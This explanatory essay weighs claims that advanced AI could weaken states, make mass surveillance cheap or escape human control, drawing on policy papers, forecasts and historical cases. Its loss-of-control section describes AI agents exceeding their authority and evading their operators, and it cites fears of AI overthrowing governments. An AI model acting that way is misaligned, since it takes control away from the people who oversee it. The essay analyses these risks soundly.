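# Could advanced AI erode the nation-state system and enable overbearing surveillance? The arguments and evidence on both sides

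## The three claims and what each would take to be true

The debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the state is about who will hold power, and over whom, if machines do much of the work that people now do in companies, armies and government offices. It involves three claims. The weak-state claim is that AI will shift power from states to companies, small groups or the AI systems themselves. The surveillance claim is that AI will let a government or a company watch everybody. The loss-of-control claim is that people will no longer be able to control AI, or the institutions that come to depend on it.

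Writers often make all three claims together, although they are hard to reconcile. Under the weak-state claim, governments cannot enforce their own decisions, but the surveillance claim usually involves governments that can enforce nearly anything.

Each claim also has weaker and stronger versions. A company refusing a government contract and a company replacing a government would both loosely count as a state losing power, but evidence of the first proves little about the second. Splitting the claims into steps makes it easier to check which parts have happened.

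### What makes a state a state

The usual definition of a state comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 described it as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Private guards use force too, but only with the state's permission. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states, requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. In practice a government also needs taxes to pay for its police and courts, and it needs other governments to recognize it as the one that speaks for the territory.

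Thomas Hobbes, writing during the English Civil War, argued that people without effective government live in fear of one another, so they agree to obey such a body in exchange for protection. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) applies that bargain to computer security.

Sovereignty is the right and practical ability to make and enforce final decisions within a territory. State capacity is a government's narrower ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting a tax or running a school. AI could increase one while reducing the other. For example, a tax office that rents software from an AI company may catch more evaders, which would increase state capacity. But if the company can switch the software off during a dispute, the government has given up some sovereignty.

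In the nation-state system, states hold final authority over their territory and recognise one another as the main actors in world politics. Eroding that system would take much more than embarrassing one government.

### The claim that states lose power

In its full form, the weak-state claim requires all of the following:

1. Someone other than a state holds an AI capability that matters for ruling, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, design new weapons or run large parts of an economy.
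2. Governments cannot match it, either by building their own or by buying it.
3. Governments cannot regulate the holder, because they do not understand the technology, cannot detect violations or have no penalty that hurts.
4. Governments cannot seize the data centres and the models.
5. The holder's advantage reaches force, taxation, territory or recognition.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal gives reasons to worry about states' ability to regulate AI companies. The leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, and they could set technical standards that pre-empt government rules. They could also cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital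 space. By the definition above, this counts as sovereignty only if the company has the last word when a government objects. Segal treats the question of who should govern AI as unanswered.

The word "weaker" matters in that argument because if an American company cuts off a small country with the US government's backing, power has moved from one state to another and the nation-state system is intact.

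It is easy to overlook the possibility that a government will seize a company's AI. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sketches four scenarios in which different parties lead AI development: American companies, the US government, China, or a consortium of governments and industry. Only the company-led scenario fits the weak-state claim at all well. In the US takeover scenario, fear of catastrophe leads the US government to nationalise and regulate until it and a few partners hold a monopoly on AI computing resources, data centres, algorithms and talent. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and they are in some tension with its view that AI lacks the chokepoints that helped governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But they illustrate a difficulty for the weak-state claim, which is that a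 government has a stronger motive to seize a company's AI the more dangerous that AI looks.

### The claim that surveillance becomes pervasive

Police conducting targeted surveillance start with a suspect, and in many countries they have to persuade a judge before they tap a phone or follow a car. Mass surveillance instead means recording the whole population and searching the records for suspects. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how far a state can record and measure a society, and therefore govern it. Mass surveillance makes a society legible down to the individual, with records that are kept up to date.

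For AI to enable overbearing surveillance, the watcher first needs data on nearly everyone, from cameras, phones, payments or online accounts. It must be able to obtain and combine those data, whether by law, purchase or force. Software then has to analyze them cheaply, and with few enough false positives (people wrongly flagged) for the results to be useful. Finally, someone has to act on the results, since an alert is little use to a police force with nobody to send. Researchers can check each of these conditions in a particular city today, which makes this the most testable of the three claims.

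Surveillance becomes overbearing only if courts, legislatures, journalists and voters also all fail to restrain whoever is watching. The number of cameras is weak evidence of this failure, because two cities with the same equipment can have very different courts.

Companies, not only governments, can conduct surveillance. Pavel and colleagues point out that large technology companies already gather data on people's locations, activities and habits. These companies cannot arrest anyone, but they can sell or give that data to a body that can.

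### The claim that people lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or the institutions those systems run. This could happen in two ways. AI systems could pursue something their operators do not want, and the operators could be unable to stop them. Or, in what researchers call gradual disempowerment, AI systems could keep following instructions while companies and ministries replace people with AI step by step, until the people who remain have little influence over the result.

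The disobedience story usually involves AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. For the story to come true, an agent must be able to do consequential things without a person's help, and it must do something that the people responsible for it would have forbidden. Those people must then fail to notice in time or be unable to stop it. The loss of control must also last. Engineers who shut down an agent the same afternoon it breaks out of a test have kept control, even though the agent exceeded its authority.

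The tests for gradual disempowerment are less clear-cut: whether officials can explain and overturn the decisions they sign, whether an agency could still do its work with the AI switched off, and whether governments still need large numbers of people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

The word "people" is also ambiguous. A ruler might keep perfect control of AI systems that no citizen can influence. The ruler's engineers would report no problem, even though the citizens had lost control.

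### Too weak and too strong at once

A government that cannot regulate or seize a company's AI would struggle to use that AI to surveil its whole population. Someone who believes both the weak-state claim and the surveillance claim therefore has to explain how both could be true, and there are three main explanations.

AI may well affect countries differently, because they start with different balances of power between state and society. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the range in which state and society are each strong enough to check the other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places Britain and the United States inside that range, China and Iran on the side of state dominance, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo low on both state and societal strength. Those placements largely match the labels in Acemoglu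 and Robinson's own book, so they illustrate the idea more than they independently support it. Segal draws a related contrast between China, where the Communist Party clearly commands the technology companies, and the United States, where the balance between companies and the state remains unsettled.

Alternatively, one danger may lead to the other. If companies or small groups gain the means to do great harm, governments have a reason to watch everyone, and frightened citizens have a reason to let them. In Hobbes's bargain, citizens obey the state in return for protection. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* adds that the state benefits when citizens keep some threat in mind, because the bargain is worthwhile to them only while they have something to fear. If this account is right, surveillance powers should grow after scares.

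Or the contest between states and companies may matter less than it seems, because citizens lose power whichever side wins. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) takes roughly this view. It argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, replaces human labour across most of the economy, the basis of the social contract erodes and economic power becomes concentrated in a few hands. On this view, a government's victory over a company in some dispute shows very little about whether citizens are keeping power. A better test is whether ordinary people can still withhold something their rulers need.

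The camps in the debate overlap. Analysts of geopolitics such as Segal mostly ask how states and companies will share control, and expect both to survive. Part of the AI safety community, a small group of researchers and nonprofits, fears that AI systems will overpower humanity within years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" of mass deaths or an overthrown government within six months. The magazine calls the overthrow timeline an outlier. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes that AI systems form a Leviathan to restrain dangerous AIs, but acknowledges that this could itself concentrate power.

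On the sceptical side, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds current AI impressive but far less capable in real work than the influential forecasts imply. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further and treats AGI as a "sociotechnical fiction", a speculative entity that its promoters present as an inevitable fact.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Several of these arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet, so it matters how far along the technology is. One widely shared measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion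 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A 16-hour horizon applies to METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. It does not mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, or that it can do any job a person does in two days. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. If that ratio still held, a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to about 10 to 24 minutes on visual computer use. The ratio comes from older models and may well have changed, but running a ministry or a police force differs even more from METR's tasks than visual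 computer use does.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept growing exponentially. Judgement lagged behind. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

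One company's internal figures are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

Forecasters who look at this evidence disagree by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their minds after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By their account, the *Assessment*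 estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Outsiders can hardly check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar metric.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is at the slow end, with a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone can score such forecasts. The panel's demanding standard requires AI to outperform professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Definitions explain part of the spread, but people disagree even when they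 answer the same question. In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can achieve it.

Track records give some reason to move the slow forecasts earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Naam's evidence suggests slower progress. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both can be right, since AI may exceed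 expectations on benchmarks while its performance in everyday work lags behind. An argument about the state that holds only if AGI arrives by 2028 therefore deserves less confidence than one that holds with today's systems.

### What evidence exists for each claim

The surveillance claim has the broadest evidence because AI surveillance systems already exist. Researchers can observe them in use, and economists can test whether governments buy them after unrest and whether unrest then falls.

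For the weak-state claim, analysts can measure who holds the computing power, the money and the leading models. They can also study one well-documented conflict, the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. But chip counts are weak evidence of what a government would do once it felt threatened, and a single American dispute may be a poor guide to other countries.

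Evidence on loss of control comes from tests and from incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority. It is relevant to the scenario in which AI systems disobey people, but hardly at all to gradual disempowerment, for which the argument is still mostly theoretical.

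## Arguments that AI weakens states, and the replies

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) ask how AGI would affect the "narrow corridor", Acemoglu and Robinson's term for the balance between state and society. A society leaves the corridor when its state becomes either too strong for anyone to restrain, which Acemoglu and Robinson call a despotic Leviathan, or too weak to keep order or protect rights, which they call an absent Leviathan.

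Staying between the two is hard because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and because new technology can shift the balance without anyone intending it. Bullock and his co-authors cite the argument that factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people power over elites and made democracy more likely. AGI might take away that power or give people new kinds of power.

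### Three levels of government

Bullock and colleagues look for changes at three levels, the lowest of which is the individual decision. Agencies now use AI mostly to sort data and advise officials, and the research that Bullock and colleagues draw on recommends full automation only for simple, repetitive decisions. AGI could also make decisions that need judgement, which might be fairer in some cases. For example, US tax authorities audit low-income claimants of one tax credit unusually often, partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software. A better system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish software for a bad decision, and if many agencies share a faulty model, they could all make the same mistake.

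The next level is the organisation of agencies. As decisions move from local officials to a central system, the few people who run that system come to control the agency. The highest level is democratic input, where citizens might use "digital twins", software models of their own preferences, to vote or comment for them. Governments could learn much more from these twins than from an election, provided the twins are accurate and nobody tampers with them.

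Most of these dangers involve a state that is too centralised or unaccountable, which is the despotic side of the corridor. The argument for an absent Leviathan is that if AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among government agencies, the state loses capacity and legitimacy relative to them.

The framework is awkward for this debate because "society" includes voters, militias and Google. When power shifts from the government to a company, society therefore looks stronger, even if citizens gain nothing.

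### Cheap attacks by small groups

A technology that lets small groups do great harm could undermine Hobbes's bargain, in which people obey the state in return for protection. Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, makes this argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. In September 2001, nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, and soon afterwards anthrax letters killed five. Hammond worries that AI will further reduce the number of people needed for an attack, and that the means of attack will spread faster than the means of defence.

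*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, published in The New Atlantis, uses drones as its main example. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers deep inside Russia with drones that it had smuggled in by truck. It had trained the drones on photographs of a retired aircraft in a museum so that they could recognise the bombers and their weak points. Twelve days later Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites before an air attack. The essay infers that rebels and terrorists will be able to carry out similar attacks, and that distance from the border will no longer protect a country's infrastructure.

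The two attacks don't sufficiently support that inference, because states carried out both with the support of intelligence services. The drones were cheap, but finding the targets and smuggling the drones into position may not have been. AI might eventually make the planning cheap too, which would make the argument much stronger.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, makes a broader version of the argument in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He argues that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and that societies have almost never contained one, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. He expects AI and synthetic biology to spread too, because companies want profits, states fear falling behind and researchers want recognition. Both technologies, he says, let a few people affect very many others, and they are arriving when many governments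 already struggle to keep their citizens safe.

Suleyman expects power to both fragment and concentrate. Armed movements could govern territory, as Hezbollah has done in Lebanon, while the largest companies and the most repressive governments also gain power. He thinks governments face a dilemma because leaving the technology open invites catastrophe, while shutting it down would require surveillance on a dystopian scale. His proposed solution depends on capable states to license and audit AI developers and to use the scarcity of advanced chips to gain time. One of his main examples is WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The attackers used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, so a state did lose control of a weapon. But the American and British governments later blamed North Korea, so this too was probably an attack by a state.

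The aftermath of 2001 is also evidence against the prediction that cheap attacks will dissolve governments. Congress passed the Patriot Act, and the government tightened border controls and paid for new surveillance, much of which outlasted the fear of terrorism. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that the fear of flying led to 1,600 additional road deaths in a year. The government's response fits the prediction that surveillance powers grow after scares, and AI seems likely to produce the same pattern in countries whose governments work reasonably well. But the New Atlantis essay predicts that some fragile governments in the Middle East and Africa will lose control of territory, while Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia adapt.

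### Security as a private service

Hammond calls another route to state weakness "techno-feudalist" and compares it to an airport. Airports scan faces, search everyone and restrict what people may carry, and travellers accept this because they would otherwise have to take the bus. If AI creates security and privacy risks in every shared space, he expects schools, shops and neighbourhoods to operate the same way.

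Private owners would have an advantage over liberal governments, because constitutional rights mostly restrict the state. In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond imagines an almost perfect lie detector. The US Constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face, and a law against this would be hard to enforce. Hammond concludes that AI will probably weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, since companies face fewer restrictions and adopt the technology faster.

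The third Foundation for American Innovation essay follows this through to about 2045. In its scenario, people who can afford private schools, security and dispute resolution stop relying on the public versions. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from labour to capital, and the federal government ends up doing little more than managing contracts. Some cities reincorporate as company towns with checkpoints. The scenario assumes that the US government changes little or not at all for two decades, so it is better read as a warning about inaction than as a forecast.

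The airport is a strange example of government retreat, because the state took over passenger screening in the United States when the threat became serious. Private contractors hired by airlines did the screening before September 2001, and Congress then created a federal agency to do it. Hammond's other example, ride-hailing, supports him better. He reports that the taxi share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, as private platforms replaced a public commission in setting the rules. Even so, New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018 and set minimum pay for drivers, and London twice refused to renew Uber's licence before courts let the company continue.

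Hammond also raises one of the best objections to his own scenario. Small private jurisdictions are vulnerable to conquest, and they gain by merging, sharing laws and pooling their defence. If this happens often enough, states form again, roughly as they did in Europe. He thinks AI could prevent this by making it much easier for private groups to bargain, monitor one another and enforce agreements.

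The same fall in costs would also help governments. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines reached new places, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew. This evidence comes from one country and older technology, but it suggests that cheaper monitoring can expand a state, contrary to the techno-feudalist story.

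### Dependence on a few suppliers

A government that cannot perform its functions without a particular company may keep them all and still lose the final say over them. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), Ian Bremmer, the analyst whom Segal quotes, calls a world in which this is common "technopolar", meaning that large technology companies act as geopolitical powers themselves. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he claims that the internet could end the state system that dates from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

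Bremmer's best example came later. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, kept the country connected. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* says that months later Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships because he feared escalation. A private citizen had made a decision that normally belongs to a president or a defence minister. The Pentagon reduced the problem in 2023 by signing a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, although this still left it dependent on SpaceX.

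Bremmer revised the thesis in that 2025 article. In 2021 he had thought that companies might displace governments, or that governments might reassert control over a divided internet, but by 2025 he saw a mixture of the two. Washington had banned exports of advanced chips to China, Beijing had brought its technology companies under control, and firms with close government ties, such as Microsoft and Palantir, were thriving. Some technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state now wanted to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 US election and received wide authority over the federal government. Bremmer now feared that state and corporate power would fuse and escape democratic control.

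The Musk example soon became outdated. Musk left the government within weeks of the article, and in June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel federal contracts with Musk's companies. Musk responded by threatening to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Each had something the other needed, which fits the revised thesis better than the original one. Khanna and Srinivasan report in *The Rise of Web3* that the political scientist Stephen Walt rejected the original thesis from the start, replying that nation-states would remain dominant.

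*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) classifies such relations more systematically, by who acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side.

| Relation | Typical means | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| Company weakens state | Resisting orders, threatening to relocate, keeping models closed to inspection | Political interference through Meta's platforms in the United States and Russia |
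| State weakens company | Fines, antitrust cases, export controls, restricting access to power or chips | European Union rules on platforms and AI |
| Company strengthens state | Surveillance, weapons, propaganda, economic growth | DeepSeek's AI models in Chinese government services |
| State strengthens company | Subsidies, lenient rules, priority access to energy and chips | US deregulation and the Stargate data-centre project |

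The table is useful mainly because it shows cooperation between companies and governments, which a story of conflict between them leaves out. The Meta case fits its row poorly. In the United States, Russia used the company's platforms to interfere in an election, so one state was acting against another. In Russia, the platforms did help dissidents, and the government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of power and cannot easily tell whether a company meant to undermine a state.

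### What governments can do to AI companies

The main reply to the argument from dependence is that companies need large data centres to train and run frontier models, and these cannot be moved out of a state's reach. They also need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their earlier demand. They suggest that a state could make a company comply by threatening to cut it off from the grid. They describe the grids as state-owned, which is wrong for much of the United States, but private utilities are also regulated.

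Chips are another point of control. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, reports that Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. The United States has restricted sales to China since 2022, even though this cost American chip companies revenue. The restrictions did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a model in January 2025 that performed comparably to OpenAI's leading models, but they show that a government can override the commercial interests of some of its most valuable companies.

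Physical control over any given AI capability weakens with time. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, matching today's best model would take an eighth of the computing power in two years and less than 1% of it in five. Governments can therefore restrict access to the newest models much more easily than to older ones, especially once developers have published the models' parameters. This matters for the argument about cheap attacks because a terrorist may need only a fixed level of capability, while a company that hopes to rival a government has to stay ahead of it.

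Governments can also tax, fine, license or take over companies. The British East India Company, the usual precedent for corporate rule, had a private army and collected taxes, but the British government took over its territory and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857. Governments bound by law have less freedom to take over companies. When President Truman seized American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he lacked the authority. A seized AI company would also be harder to use than a seized steel mill, because many of the people who know how to improve its models could resign. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a more recent test of how far a government will go.

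### Institutions slower than the technology

These powers are of limited use to a government that cannot tell when to use them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal authority from the technical ability to exercise it. A regulator can order a company to make its system transparent and still be unable to judge whether the company has complied. Secrecy adds to the problem. OpenAI, for example, declined to disclose the size, hardware or training method of its GPT-4 model.

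Hammond also expects agencies to get more work than they can handle. In his scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and the regulator falls behind on reviewing new medicines. People then turn to private arbitration, unapproved medicines and commercial safety ratings because courts and regulators take too long.

One reply is that the agencies can use AI too. A court facing ten times as many filings could use software to summarise them, and a tax office could use it to analyse the returns that AI accountants produce. It is less clear whether they will. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation in India of a model that identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. As a result, state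 capacity rose by less than the model's accuracy would suggest.

Governments also have tools that require little technical understanding. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, officials can fine a large platform up to 6% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules, and they don't need to be able to build the platform to do so. Some sceptics add that businesses are also slow to adopt AI, which would give agencies time to catch up. Singh and Reuel argue that what looks like a loss of state power now may turn out to be a delay.

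However, blunt tools do more harm to a country once it depends on the company. In 2008 governments had the legal power to let large banks fail, but after Lehman Brothers collapsed they mostly judged that using it again would do too much damage. An AI company whose systems ran hospitals, payments and tax collection could end up with similar protection. A rich state seems more likely to lose control this way than by losing an open confrontation with a company, and it could happen without anyone at the company wanting political power.

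### The printing press and the internet

Hammond supports his argument with the history of the printing press. The Foundation for American Innovation essays connect the English Civil War of the 1640s to a rapid rise in printing, which helped religious and political dissenters find one another and showed people how much their neighbours disagreed with them. Censorship broke down, and England executed its king within a few years.

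The war had many causes and began almost two centuries after the invention of printing, so the essay's causal claim is hard to test. Some of the details also point towards a stronger state. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but they had largely lapsed by 1641, and Parliament restored licensing in 1643. That year it also introduced an excise tax that outlasted the war. Hammond says that printing ultimately helped to consolidate the modern nation-state. The analogy with the press therefore supports a prediction of violent transition much better than a prediction that states will disappear.

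The internet is a closer comparison, because in the 1990s people predicted that it would end the state's authority. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (February 1996), John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told governments that they had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcement that internet users needed to fear, since people there had no bodies to coerce. A year later, in *The Sovereign Individual*, James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg argued that encrypted digital money would let the most productive people put their wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors. Governments would then have to compete for them as businesses compete for customers, and the nation-state would decay.

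They were right about some of the technology, such as cryptocurrency, which criminals use to launder money. But internet users still lived in physical places, and the companies that served them had offices, bank accounts and employees that governments could reach. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. China built a national system of internet filters. Many governments now require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers, and Bitcoin's public ledger helps investigators trace payments. Rich countries still collect taxes worth about a third of national income on average, roughly the same share as in the late 1990s.

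The internet helped bring down governments, most clearly in the Arab Spring of 2011, but a state can survive the fall of its government. Egypt's president lost power, and the army was back in charge two years later. In Libya and Yemen, which had weaker institutions, the state itself broke apart. Hammond notes that China's leaders studied the uprisings and invested more in controlling the internet.

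AI differs from the early internet in ways that support both sides of the argument. Frontier AI depends more heavily on a small number of large data centers and chip factories, which makes it easier to control than websites were. But the internet mostly moved information, while AGI could do the work that governments now need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to do. The failed predictions of the 1990s are a good reason to distrust claims that the law can't control a technology, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that might replace the people who enforce the law.

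### All states, or the weaker ones

Most of the replies above work best for the United States and China. A government can threaten to cut the power to a data centre only if the data centre is on its territory, and Song and colleagues count about 160 countries that depend on AI infrastructure abroad. These countries often depend on the supplier's home government as well as on the supplier. The United Arab Emirates, for example, gained access to advanced American computing power by accepting US export controls and limits on its work with China. That deal gave the American government some control over Emirati decisions.

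Engin and colleagues think the problem is worst in the Global South, where governments may hold legal authority over systems that have foreign owners and run on foreign infrastructure, and where regulators have far fewer lawyers and engineers than the companies they supervise. The Tony Blair Institute is more optimistic, arguing that countries should give up on self-sufficiency, secure access to the best foreign models and keep enough computing power at home for essential services. This is sensible advice for a country that could never afford a frontier model, though the institute's largest donor, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments.

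Even the two leading powers depend on others. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, cites China's dominance in rare earths, metals that many advanced industries need, as evidence that the United States is no longer the only country that controls economic chokepoints. In this case states exert the pressure, mostly on each other.

In the weakest countries, a company might come to govern territory directly. The New Atlantis essay's suggested model is the Hudson's Bay Company, which ruled much of what is now Canada, raised militias and negotiated with indigenous peoples. But the company ruled under a British royal charter, and its territory passed to Canada in 1870. An AI company that governed a collapsed state with US government support would depend on a state in much the same way.

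## Arguments that AI makes mass surveillance cheap, and the replies

A government strong enough to regulate or seize an AI company is also strong enough to use AI on its own citizens. The main reason to expect this is the falling cost of labour. Computers long ago made it cheap to collect information about people, but no government could hire enough staff to read or listen to it all, and AI can now do much of that work.

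### Collecting and listening

Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying, although the term "mass surveillance" usually covers both. Surveillance shows where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, while spying reveals what they say. Phones, payment cards and apps automated surveillance by producing records that software can sort. Spying remained expensive because an agency that tapped a phone still had to pay someone to make sense of the conversations. Language models can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page and sort millions of conversations by topic, so Schneier expects spying to become a mass activity too.

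An agency could also search stored conversations without a suspect in mind. Analysts can already search location data this way, for example by looking for pairs of phones that approached each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart. With transcripts, they could find out who plans to attend a protest, or who gave the instructions that a group later followed.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the usual example of an agency with more data than it could analyse. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, says that after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of its collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress any success beyond catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents, thinks AI has removed the limit on analysis, so that pervasive surveillance now depends only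 on policy and budgets. But the NSA may have found little because the data contained few plots, in which case better analysis would not find many more. Ball's main scenario, in which US agencies use AI to break up a protest movement before any protests take place, is hypothetical, though he argues that all the technology it needs is already in use.

### The Stasi

East Germany shows how many people mass surveillance required when humans did all the work. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had just over 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the archive that holds its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, higher than an earlier estimate of 174,000, and puts the population at 16 million. The Stasi therefore had about one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85.

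This can't literally have kept all of East German society under "total surveillance", as the archive says it did. To hear half an hour of speech a day from each of 16 million people, the Stasi would have needed a million listeners working eight-hour shifts, or eleven times its full-time staff. Instead it opened mail, bugged the homes of selected critics and relied on informers. The informers were ordinary citizens with ordinary jobs, and they did most of the filtering by reporting what seemed important.

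### What a machine listener costs

If a government wanted to monitor one million people who each speak for 30 minutes a day, it would have 500,000 hours of speech to review daily, enough to occupy 62,500 listeners on eight-hour shifts. Each person's daily speech would come to about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process and their developers charge for.

| Task | Amount per day | Price | Cost per day |
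|---|---|---|---|
| People listen | 62,500 shifts | $50 per shift (assumed) | $3.1 million |
| A model reads the transcripts | 6 billion tokens | $1 per million tokens | $6,000 |
| The model writes a short note on each person | 100 million tokens | $5 per million tokens | $500 |
| Software transcribes the speech | 30 million minutes | $0.006 per minute | $180,000 |

The two prices for the model are what Anthropic charged for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, at its release in October 2025. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, at $0.05 per million input tokens. Using it would reduce the cost of reading to $300, but it would probably make more mistakes.

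Transcription costs 30 times as much as reading in this example. The example uses OpenAI's 2023 launch price for its Whisper transcription service, but a government could pay much less by running a published transcription model on its own computers. Even at list prices, the three automated tasks cost about 6% as much as the human listeners would. Monitoring all 16 million East Germans this way would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

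The table leaves out the costs of storage, collection and follow-up. Storing text is cheap, but collection may not be, because the government needs access to phone networks or to microphones near everyone. If the model flagged 1% of the million people each day and an officer spent an hour following up on each, the agency would need 1,250 officers just for follow-up.

Reading surveillance data cheaply doesn't guarantee that a surveillance system works. Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, quotes the economist Martin Beraja, who says AI gives poor autocracies the deterrent effect of a patrol without the expense of a patrol force. But Olvera also cites Steven Feldstein, who interviewed staff at security agencies around the world and found that the agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do. Their departments also fail to share data.

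### Enforcing every law every time

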